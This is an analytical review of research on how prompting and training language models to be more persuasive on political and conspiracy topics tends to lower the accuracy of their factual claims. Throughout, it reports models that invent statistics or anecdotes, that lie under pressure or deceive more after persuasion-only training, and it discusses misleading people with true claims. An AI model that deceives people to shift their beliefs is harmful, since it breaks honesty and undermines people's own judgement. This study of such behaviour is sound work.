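# Whether the persuasion–accuracy tradeoff in language models is inherent or avoidable

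## What is traded against what, and what "inherent" could mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people think in a short conversation. Researchers have measured this effect on political issues, conspiracy theories and donations to charity, and have also checked whether the models' claims are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models and found that the prompts and training that made them more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with several universities, wrote in *How do AI models persuade?* that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. David Rand, a co-author, told Science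 News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Yet the same team warned that optimising a model for persuasion may make it less truthful. Both statements can be correct, because the first is about which claims persuade people and the second is about how optimisation changes a model. Much of the dispute over whether the tradeoff is "inherent" comes from confusing the two.

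### Measuring persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants read a statement of opinion and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a model instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group. Everyone rates the statement again at the end. In the 2025 study, the participants were UK adults, and their conversations ran from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average.

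The persuasive effect is the average change in people's stated agreement or belief that a message or conversation causes, measured in points on the rating scale. Suppose a persuaded group and a control group both start at an average of 45, and the persuaded group finishes at 58 and the control group at 47. The persuaded group moved 13 points, but 2 of those would have come anyway, perhaps from thinking about the question twice, so the effect is 11. Hackenburg and colleagues take the gap between the two groups' final ratings and use the earlier ratings only to make the estimate more precise. This measure is easy to mistake for a before-and-after change. Stafford first described it that way in *Language models are persuasive*, and printed a correction after Ben Tappin, a lead author on the Hackenburg study, explained the method.

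Other studies measure persuasion against different baselines, so 10 points in one study need not be the same quantity as 10 points in another. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had no control group and reported how far each person's own rating moved. As a reasonable shortcut, it relied on earlier work in which people who discussed an unrelated topic with a chatbot barely changed their beliefs.

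Random assignment also has a limit, since it identifies the effect of assigning people to a model with certain instructions. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that it does not by itself identify the effect of the conversation's content, because participants help shape that content, and the traits that lead them into one kind of exchange may also affect how far their opinions move. A sceptic who keeps demanding evidence, for example, will probably get more facts and may also be harder to convince. So if an instruction to use many facts makes a model more persuasive and less accurate, the experiment shows that the instruction caused both changes, but not whether the inaccurate claims did any of the persuading.

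### Scoring accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy using fact-checkable claims, which are statements that can be checked against evidence, such as "Unemployment fell last year", rather than opinions or value judgements, such as "The government should do more about unemployment". They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extract these claims from every message, and then had a version of the model with web search rate each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, calculated the accurate share for each conversation that contained any claims, and averaged those shares. Two professional fact-checkers also extracted and rated claims by hand for 198 messages. Their results correlated with the automated ones at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is good agreement,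 although all 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o.

Measured claim accuracy depends on details that differ between studies. Costello and colleagues used a different search model and called a claim false only if it scored below 40, so a claim that scores 45 is not false by their measure but is inaccurate by the other. The material available online also changes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reuses the 2025 procedure, lists this as one possible reason its scores differ from the earlier ones.

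Accuracy, measured as a share of claims, can also fall while the number of accurate claims rises. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 claims in a conversation, 8 of them accurate, and a new prompt leads it to make 25, 16 of them accurate. Its accuracy drops from 80% to 64%, but the listener hears twice as many true claims, and 9 false ones instead of 2. Someone who cares about what people learn and someone who cares about how many falsehoods circulate could judge that change in opposite ways. Information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, therefore matters alongside the accuracy score.

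### How developers make a model more persuasive

The easiest method is a prompt. An information prompt, for instance, is an instruction to persuade by presenting many facts and much evidence. The alternative is post-training, in which developers shape a model's behavior after its initial training on a large amount of text. In the simplest form of post-training, they show the model examples of good conversations and adjust it to produce similar ones.

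A reward model is a second model that predicts how good an output is. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would shift people's opinions. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This changes which replies people see without changing the persuading model.

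Reinforcement learning does change the model. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. The listener was another language model playing a juror, which stated a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. In the basic version, the score was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. This is an outcome-only reward, meaning that it counts how far the listener's belief moved and ignores how the persuader moved it. Results with a simulated juror may not carry over to people.

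### Accurate, honest and not misleading

Suppose a chatbot argues for a bypass around a town and states that road deaths there doubled last year. The claim is accurate if the records show a doubling. It is honest if the chatbot would give the same answer when asked neutrally about road deaths. But if deaths rose from one to two after falling for a decade, an accurate and honest claim can still leave the listener with a less accurate picture of the town's roads than before. Misleading people with true statements in this way is called paltering.

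To measure honesty, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025, *The MASK Benchmark*) ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief, B. They then give the model a reason to say something else and record its statement, S. If S differs from B, they count a lie. Their "accuracy" is whether B matches the truth, T, whereas persuasion studies check S against the evidence for T. An inaccurate claim in a persuasion study can therefore come from a model repeating a false belief or contradicting a true one. Both get the same score, but the remedies probably differ, since better information does little for a model that already has the right answer. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

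Neither measure captures what the listener ends up believing. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this, called belief misalignment. It measures how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth on a set of features with known values (in one setting, five facts about a house for sale). Policy opinions have no such known values. No fact-checker can establish the correct level of agreement with a tax rise, so studies of political persuasion can score the claims but not the conclusion. The conclusion is easier to check for conspiracy theories, where Costello and colleagues separate the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion the claims support.

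The tradeoff in dispute concerns the accuracy of claims. A model could escape it completely and still mislead people.

### Three meanings of "inherent"

Someone who calls the tradeoff inherent may mean that falsehood itself persuades, because a persuader who isn't limited to real statistics can invent ones as dramatic and convenient as the argument requires. If this advantage is large, every truthful persuader, human or machine, is at a disadvantage that no training method will remove. The ideal test would hold the number, length and tone of the claims constant and vary only their truth. Researchers can approximate it by telling a model to fabricate and testing whether it persuades better than the same model without that instruction, or by comparing many conditions and testing whether inaccurate claims predict a larger persuasive effect once the total number of claims is held constant.

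A different claim is that optimising for persuasion alone erodes accuracy. This can happen even if falsehoods are no more persuasive than truths, as long as they are easier to produce, because a reward based only on belief change gives a model no reason to take the harder route. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it hard. Researchers can test the claim by training a model on persuasion alone and counting its false claims before and after. El and Zou (2025) ran experiments of this type in *Moloch's Bargain*, using simulated customers, voters and social media users, and deception rose along with success. Such a result shows that accuracy erodes under a particular training recipe, but it gives no reason to think that a recipe which also rewarded accuracy would fail.

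The most demanding meaning concerns the best that anyone could build. Even if developers pursue both goals, the most persuasive achievable system might be less accurate than the most accurate one. Write P(s) for the persuasive effect of a system s and A(s) for its claim accuracy, and let F(a) be the largest persuasive effect available among systems whose accuracy is at least a:

$$F(a) = \max\{P(s) : A(s) \ge a\}$$

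Raising the accuracy requirement a can only remove systems from the pool, so F can only stay level or fall. The tradeoff is inherent in this sense if F is lower at the highest achievable accuracy than with no requirement. The size of the drop matters as much as whether there is one, since few people would call a loss of a tenth of a point a serious dilemma.

This last kind of tradeoff can exist even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. Suppose each extra claim, true or false, persuades a little, and a topic has a limited number of relevant truths. A persuader who may invent claims can then keep going after a truthful one has run out. So whether the tradeoff is inherent probably depends on the position a model has to defend. For example, there are far more true claims in favour of vaccination than in favour of a flat Earth.

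### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that cannot become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Four hypothetical systems illustrate this.

| System | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 80% |
| B | 7 | 72% |
| C | 9 | 62% |
| D | 8 | 88% |

System D beats A and B on both measures, so A and B lie inside the frontier, and anyone who cares about persuasion and accuracy has no reason to use them. C is more persuasive than D but less accurate, so both are on the frontier. If no other systems were possible, the tradeoff would be real, and gaining the last point of persuasion would mean losing 26 percentage points of accuracy.

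A researcher who tested only A, B and C would find that accuracy falls steadily as persuasion rises, with a correlation close to −1. From that trend, the researcher would expect a system with an effect of 8 points to be about 67% accurate, but D, which has that effect, is 88% accurate. If D's developers then raised its effect to 10 points with no loss of accuracy, D would beat the others on both measures and the tradeoff among the four would disappear, but the correlation across A, B and C would not change. The results for those three systems are therefore consistent with either a steep tradeoff at the frontier or none.

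Correlations inside the frontier depend on what happens to vary. Among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues gave identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, which taken alone would suggest that the two goals go together. Random assignment does not solve this problem either. An experiment can show that a prompt moves a model from A to C, but even if that prompt cannot move it to D, a different method might.

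A single system that matched both the most persuasive existing systems and the most accurate ones would show that the tradeoff among them was avoidable. Failure to build such a system is weaker evidence that the tradeoff is inherent, since the next attempt might succeed. Wei and colleagues seek the largest belief shift a system can produce while meeting a minimum standard of conduct, which covers coercion as well as fabrication. The frontier they plot joins the best systems they managed to train, so the true frontier could lie well beyond it.

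## The experiments that found accuracy falling as persuasion rose

Most of the evidence for a tradeoff comes from a single project, posted as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. The researchers varied several things that might make a model more persuasive and checked 466,769 claims from the resulting conversations, so most of their persuasion results have a matching accuracy result.

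### The design

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read about one policy, such as lifting the two-child cap on benefits or letting police use live facial recognition in public, and then answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions asked whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Their rating was the average of the three answers, with the second reversed. The earliest conversations covered ten policies, and the later ones drew on 697 others. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats, dogs or e-books.

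The models ranged from small open ones, which anyone can download and retrain, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The researchers trained the open models to chat using 100,000 ordinary conversations. OpenAI and xAI had already trained theirs, using methods they don't disclose.

Giving a model personal information about the participant, one of the things people worry about most, added only 0.43 points of persuasion. Talking to a model moved people about 3 points more than reading a 200-word message from it, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The largest gains in persuasion came from prompts and post-training, and accuracy also fell with these methods.

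### Eight prompts

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The other seven each described a strategy, and the table compares their persuasive effects with that of the basic prompt.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Difference from the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 |
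| Mega | Mix and match the other six strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Tell an emotional story about somebody | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the person's own values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask questions and listen before arguing | −1.53 |

The models seem to have followed these instructions. GPT-4o rated a sample of 1,000 conversations for each strategy, and the intended strategy scored highest for every prompt, although no human checked those ratings.

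The researchers did not tell the model in any of the eight prompts that its claims had to be true. In the information prompt, they asked for compelling evidence that the person was unlikely to know already, with citations to specific studies, in an authoritative tone. A model that runs out of real facts of this kind can still follow the instruction by inventing some. The storytelling prompt practically required invention, because the researchers asked for a story about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person", and a chatbot has no such person to describe. Nobody can check an anonymous anecdote, so these inventions probably did not affect the accuracy scores.

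### What the information prompt cost

Across the experiments, the information prompt moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Hackenburg and colleagues compared accuracy under the information prompt with accuracy under the other seven prompts combined, and reported the results for four models. The table makes the same comparison for persuasion. It lists two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025.

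| Model | Experiment | Persuasive effect, other prompts → information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts → information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Second | 8.2 → 9.9 | 82% → 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.0 → 14.7 | 70% → 56% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Third | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Third | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
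| Grok-3 | Third | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

Persuasion rose and accuracy fell in every row, although the rise for GPT-4o in the second experiment is small enough to be chance.

The accuracy lost per point of persuasion varied widely between models, however. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy for each point of persuasion it gained, and Grok-3 lost about 10. These ratios should be similar if persuading people with facts always required the same loss of accuracy. With the information prompt, Grok-3 was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and 27 percentage points less accurate. GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o were about equally persuasive with this prompt, but GPT-4.5 was 10 percentage points more accurate. So at least some of the inaccuracy in these conversations was not needed to persuade people.

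### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o. The researchers cut each of its training conversations off at different points so that it learned to judge unfinished ones. They trained it to predict the persuasive effect and, to stop it from relying on quirks of the training data, also the participant's next message and rating of the conversation. None of these targets involved accuracy. It chose from 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third. All the candidates came from the same prompt, so the reward model could pick the best information-heavy reply but couldn't switch to a different strategy.

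The researchers applied the method to two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. On average, it raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered accuracy by 2.22 percentage points. That is roughly one point of accuracy lost for each point of persuasion gained, a much smaller loss than with the information prompt. The small model's persuasive effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about as high as that of the August 2024 GPT-4o.

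Results for the companies' own models were less clear. In the third experiment, the reward model added 0.80 points of persuasion, and accuracy changed by −0.30 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.08 to +0.47). Because the persuasion gain was so small, the interval includes both no change in accuracy and a one-for-one loss. The result is therefore consistent with either a gain in persuasion without a loss of accuracy or the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. In the second experiment, the reward model had no detectable effect on these models' persuasion or accuracy.

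According to the abstract, where these methods increased persuasiveness, they "systematically decreased factual accuracy". This slightly overstates the results for the companies' models. Beckwith wrote more accurately in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a summary from the publisher of *Science*, that gains in persuasion "often" came at the expense of truthfulness.

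### Learning from successful conversations

The researchers also fine-tuned the two Llama models on 9,270 examples of successful persuasion. To find these, they predicted each participant's final rating from their initial rating, the policy, and personal characteristics such as age and ideology. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which the participant had moved furthest beyond the prediction.

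Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and persuasion by 0.26 points, though the persuasion gain could easily be chance. This is the main exception to the pattern, and the source of the training examples may explain it. The researchers excluded conversations with the weakest persuaders, and GPT-4o supplied about three-quarters of the rest. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama models may have become more accurate by imitating GPT-4o, perhaps because they learned to make safer claims.

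The researchers gave the fine-tuned models none of the eight prompts but gave the comparison models all eight, including the information prompt. Some of the 4.89 points may therefore come from the difference in prompts rather than from the training.

One system in the study may have improved both persuasion and accuracy, although the study is best known for finding that they conflict. The researchers combined the two methods by letting the reward model choose among a fine-tuned model's replies. The combination was at least as persuasive as the reward model alone, with effects of 9.1 points for the small Llama and 9.9 for the large one, compared with 5.9 and 7.6 for the versions without either method. The researchers didn't report a separate accuracy figure for the combination, but if the two methods' effects on accuracy add up, it was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the original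 as well as 2 to 3 points more persuasive.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are the same size, as far as outsiders can tell, but OpenAI trained them differently after pretraining. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. The persuasion figure, unlike the accuracy figure, includes conversations in which the reward model chose the replies. Without those conversations, the gain in persuasion is 3.15 points.

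This is one of the largest accuracy losses in the study, but the comparison is weak evidence about what caused it. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, and nothing suggests that it was trying to make the model better at political persuasion. Perhaps it rewarded longer, more detailed answers, which people find convincing and which leave more room for error. The comparison shows that a company can make its product more persuasive and less accurate, possibly without intending either, but not that one change required the other.

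### The most persuasive conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using every method at once. They trained a statistical model to predict the persuasive effect of each combination of language model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects and measured how far those participants' views had shifted. The prediction for each conversation came from a statistical model that wasn't trained on it, which guards against picking conversations that did well by luck.

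| | Most persuasive 500 | Average conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| Persuasive effect among people who initially disagreed (points) | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Inaccurate claims | 30.0% | 16.0% |

In the July preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported slightly lower figures of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. Multiplying the published averages gives roughly 7 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 1, and 16 accurate ones instead of 5.

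The selection was based only on persuasion, so it shows one end of the frontier: what these methods would give someone who didn't care about accuracy at all. It would be more informative to pick the most persuasive conversations from conditions in which, say, at least 85% of claims were accurate, and see how many of the 15.9 points remained. The researchers didn't report an analysis like this.

### How far to trust the accuracy scores

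All of these accuracy figures depend on the automated checker and on the cut-off at 50. The losses also appear without the cut-off, though they are somewhat smaller. When the March 2025 GPT-4o received the information prompt, its average score on the full 0–100 scale fell by 15 points, while its share of accurate claims fell by 16 percentage points. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is 10 points in average score and 13 percentage points in the share of accurate claims.

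The two professional fact-checkers agreed less with each other (a correlation of about 0.67) than their average did with the checker (0.84), so part of the disagreement is probably over claims that are hard for anyone to judge. The choice of messages probably raised both correlations, because the researchers spread them evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate. Messages that differ so much are easier to rank than the mostly accurate ones models usually produce.

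A checker can also be biased despite a high correlation. If it scored every claim 15 points too low, the correlation would be the same, but many acceptable claims would fall below 50. A constant error would affect the overall level of accuracy more than the differences between prompts. The problem would be more serious if the checker made larger errors in the conditions that make models persuasive.

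The information prompt could cause this because it asked for facts that people were unlikely to know. The checker had to score every claim and couldn't report that it had found no evidence. It may therefore have scored true but obscure statistics too low, or plausible inventions too high, so the direction of any error is unclear. The human ratings don't settle this, since they covered only the August 2024 GPT-4o, the model whose accuracy fell least with the information prompt. But obscurity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, the same prompt lowered that model's accuracy by 5 percentage points and Grok-3's by 28. For obscurity to explain that gap, Grok-3's facts would have to be far more obscure.

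The number of claims is less of a concern because the checker rated each claim separately, and the messages that humans checked contained up to ten claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, or about four per message in a typical seven-turn conversation.

The checking took place between April and mid-May 2025, but the first conversations dated from December 2024, so a claim about recent facts, such as the current length of hospital waiting lists, could have been correct when the model made it and out of date by the time it was checked. This may have lowered some scores in the first experiment, but it can't explain the losses in the third, where the conversations took place during the same weeks as the checking.

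The same models' accuracy also varied between experiments. Without the reward model, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second experiment and 81% in the third. For the August 2024 GPT-4o, the figures were 80% and 89%. The policies and prompts were the same both times, so the models or the checker may have changed in between. These gaps are as large as many of the effects in the study, so statements such as "GPT-4.5 is wrong 30% of the time" are unreliable. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, and all the paired results above were made that way.

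Even within an experiment, the accuracy comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because a conversation without any claims has no accuracy score. In the third experiment, this excluded about a quarter of the conversations with the other seven prompts but almost none with the information prompt. The remaining conversations may differ in topic or in how much the participant wanted to discuss facts. Counting inaccurate claims in every conversation, including conversations without any claims, would avoid this problem. By that measure, the March 2025 GPT-4o made about 2 inaccurate claims per conversation without the information prompt and about 10 with it, while its accurate claims rose from about 7 to 17.

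## More claims, less accurate claims

When the March 2025 GPT-4o received the information prompt, it made about three times as many claims, and a smaller share of them were accurate. One explanation is that more claims persuade people more, and each additional claim is less likely to be true. There is much better evidence for the first part than for the second.

### Do more claims persuade more?

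Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) averaged the number of claims and the final opinion for each of the eight prompts, then correlated the two averages. The correlation was 0.76, but the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, or from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. The slope was more precise, with each extra claim associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

Across all the conditions in the study, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the models that companies had post-trained themselves. The association is strong, but the conditions also differed in other ways. The information prompt, which produced the most claims, also called for unfamiliar evidence and an authoritative tone.

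The slope of 0.30 points per claim also fits some of the study's other results badly. The information prompt added about 18 claims to conversations with the March 2025 GPT-4o, which predicts a persuasion gain of 5.4 points, but the actual gain was 3.6. The reward model added 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations, which predicts a gain of about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. An extra claim may add more persuasion in a conversation that has few of them, but each would have to add 2 points to explain the whole gain. The reward model was probably also selecting responses with better arguments or wording.

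### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to changing the number of claims directly in their 2026 study of expert persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI model or a human, and the researchers didn't tell them which. All the AI models in these policy conversations received the information prompt. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had three weeks' notice, paid research time and the chance of a £1,000 prize. The AI models still moved people 6 points further than the debaters did.

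The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching debaters and restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They also limited some of the AI models to the length and speed of a debater's replies. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day until the average came close to the debaters'.

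| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect compared with unlimited AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |
| AI with human length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 0 |

The debaters' claim counts in the table are calculated from the reported effect of coaching, which added 1.6 claims, or 54%. The limits cut the AI's claims by two-thirds and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, leaving an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

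This result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the limits also made the AI's replies shorter and slower. But participants' ratings suggest that information was a large part of what the AI lost. Their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while those of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6 or 7. The average number of turns barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4.

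Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89, where 1 is perfect prediction. Counting only accurate claims lowered the R² to 0.75. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. These are group averages, so they don't show how much the claims contributed to any particular person's change of mind.

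Hackenburg and colleagues fitted this relationship on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion, and the thirtieth claim adds much less than the third. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the 2025 slope.

The number of claims doesn't explain the debaters' results as well. After coaching, they made fewer than half as many claims as the limited AI and were just as persuasive. Perhaps each of their claims was more persuasive, or the limits hurt the AI in ways unrelated to information. Across all the groups in these experiments, though, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI after adjusting for the number of claims.

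### Which claims do the persuading?

Another experiment suggests that models can drop many of their claims with little loss of persuasiveness. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied the instructions for a chatbot that tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument lowered it by only 3.8, so most of the effect came from evidence and counterargument. But a version told to be as brief as possible while still persuading used half the words and made a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), and it appeared to work at least as well as the standard version.

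At 0.30 points per claim, the brief version should have done about 2.5 points worse than the standard one because it made fewer claims. Instead, it did an estimated 2.7 points better, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, and the 0.30 figure was estimated from policy opinions, so it may not apply to conspiracy theories. Still, the interval excludes the predicted 2.5-point loss. Perhaps a model that has to be brief drops its weakest claims first, and those claims persuaded few people.

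Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the number of claims might matter, but their data can't separate the three. Each claim may persuade a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves.

Whether the tradeoff is avoidable depends partly on why making more claims is more persuasive. If most of the persuasion comes from one well-chosen argument, a model that can find it can leave out the other claims and their errors. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, a truthful model also needs to make many, and will struggle on topics with few relevant facts.

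The first step also seems to apply more to opinions than to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which a similar information strategy was among the most effective at changing attitudes but the least effective at changing behaviour, such as signing a petition. A campaign that wants signatures would therefore have less reason to give up accuracy to make more claims.

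### Running out of good claims

One possible explanation for the second step is the exhaustion account, which holds that further claims are less accurate because a model knows only a limited number of true, relevant claims well. Suppose a chatbot arguing for more cycle lanes has learned five good facts about them. It can use those if it needs only five claims, but if it has to make 25, it will probably move on to studies it has learned imperfectly, and then to plausible inventions.

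Let $p_k$ be the probability that the $k$-th claim in a conversation is accurate. The expected accuracy of a conversation with $n$ claims is then

$$A(n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k$$

If $p_k$ falls as $k$ rises, average accuracy falls as the number of claims in the conversation grows, even though the first few claims are just as accurate as before.

The preprint averages from Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough idea of how far it might fall: 5.6 claims at 84% accurate in the average conversation, and 22.1 at 70.3% in the most persuasive ones. If the first 5.6 claims were equally accurate in both, the accuracy of the extra claims was

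$$\frac{22.1 \times 0.703 - 5.6 \times 0.84}{22.1 - 5.6} = \frac{15.5 - 4.7}{16.5} \approx 0.66$$

About a third of the extra claims would have been inaccurate, compared with a sixth of the original ones. With the slightly different figures in the published version, 65% of the extra claims would have been accurate instead of 66%.

This calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate, partly because the most persuasive conversations came from a different mix of models and prompts, in addition to containing 16.5 more claims on average. The accuracy figures are also averages over conversations, not over claims. Suppose one conversation has 2 claims, both accurate, and another has 20, of which 10 are accurate. The average accuracy is 75%, but only 12 of the 22 claims, or 55%, are accurate. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of claims can therefore give the wrong number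 of accurate claims.

A comparison within one model avoids the first problem. The information prompt added about 18 claims to the March 2025 GPT-4o's conversations, and about 10 of them (56%) were accurate.

But both calculations assume that the original claims stayed as accurate as before. The totals would be the same if accuracy had fallen equally across all the claims, so they can't show whether the model ran out of good claims or became less careful throughout.

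### Other reasons for the fall

One way a prompt could make every claim less accurate is by making claims more specific. "Cycle lanes reduce injuries" is easier to get right than "a 2019 study of 12 cities found that cycle lanes reduced injuries by 44%", which could have the wrong year, number of cities or percentage. The information prompt asked for specific studies, so it may have made claims more specific as well as more numerous.

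A model may also hedge less. "Some research suggests that cycle lanes help local shops" can be accurate when "cycle lanes help local shops" is not. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models used fewer hedges than human persuaders, although they didn't test whether this made the models less accurate. The information prompt required an authoritative tone, which may also have reduced hedging, since it is harder to sound certain while saying that the evidence is mixed.

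These explanations predict different patterns within a conversation. If exhaustion is the cause, the first few claims should be about as accurate with the information prompt as without it, and later claims should get worse. If specificity or tone is the cause, accuracy should be lower from the first claim. Researchers could check this by plotting accuracy against claim order in existing conversations or, better, by asking a model for 5, 10 or 20 claims on the same issue in the same style. Nobody appears to have published either test of the exhaustion account in persuasion.

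### Tests on long factual answers

The closest evidence comes from research on why long answers contain more errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and checked each factual statement against Wikipedia and Google results. Accuracy fell from 94.5% in answers of about 100 words to 90.5% in answers of about 500.

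One experiment tested exhaustion by keeping the total length at about 400 words and changing the number of topics. The model wrote either 400 words about a person's early life or career, or 200 words about each. Covering both topics raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.3% for this pair, and covering two topics raised it by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points across all the pairs tested. Since the total length was the same, the lower accuracy on single topics probably came from having to say more about one subject.

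The same study found little support for two other explanations. When the researchers put an error, such as a wrong date of birth, into the first sentence, the rest of the biography was no less accurate. When they made the model write a longer passage about the person's early life first, its account of the person's career stayed about 92% accurate.

Other experiments also support the idea that errors lead to further errors. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small open models for five specific facts in a single question. Accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth. Running out of well-known facts can't easily explain this drop, because the question specified the facts, so the models couldn't start with the ones they knew best. Accuracy also fell from 45% to 24% after three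 wrong answers in a row. Some of that second drop may only reflect obscure subjects, since the researchers deliberately included many rarely viewed Wikipedia pages.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was. The increase in risk was 8% in the smallest model of one family and 71% in a larger one. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested for a causal effect by altering what models had already written. In a task of translating DNA letters by a fixed rule, adding errors to the earlier output made the next item less accurate. Accuracy also fell with length, separately from this effect, but almost all of that drop came within the first 67 items. However, the task needed no factual knowledge, so the models could not run out of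 facts.

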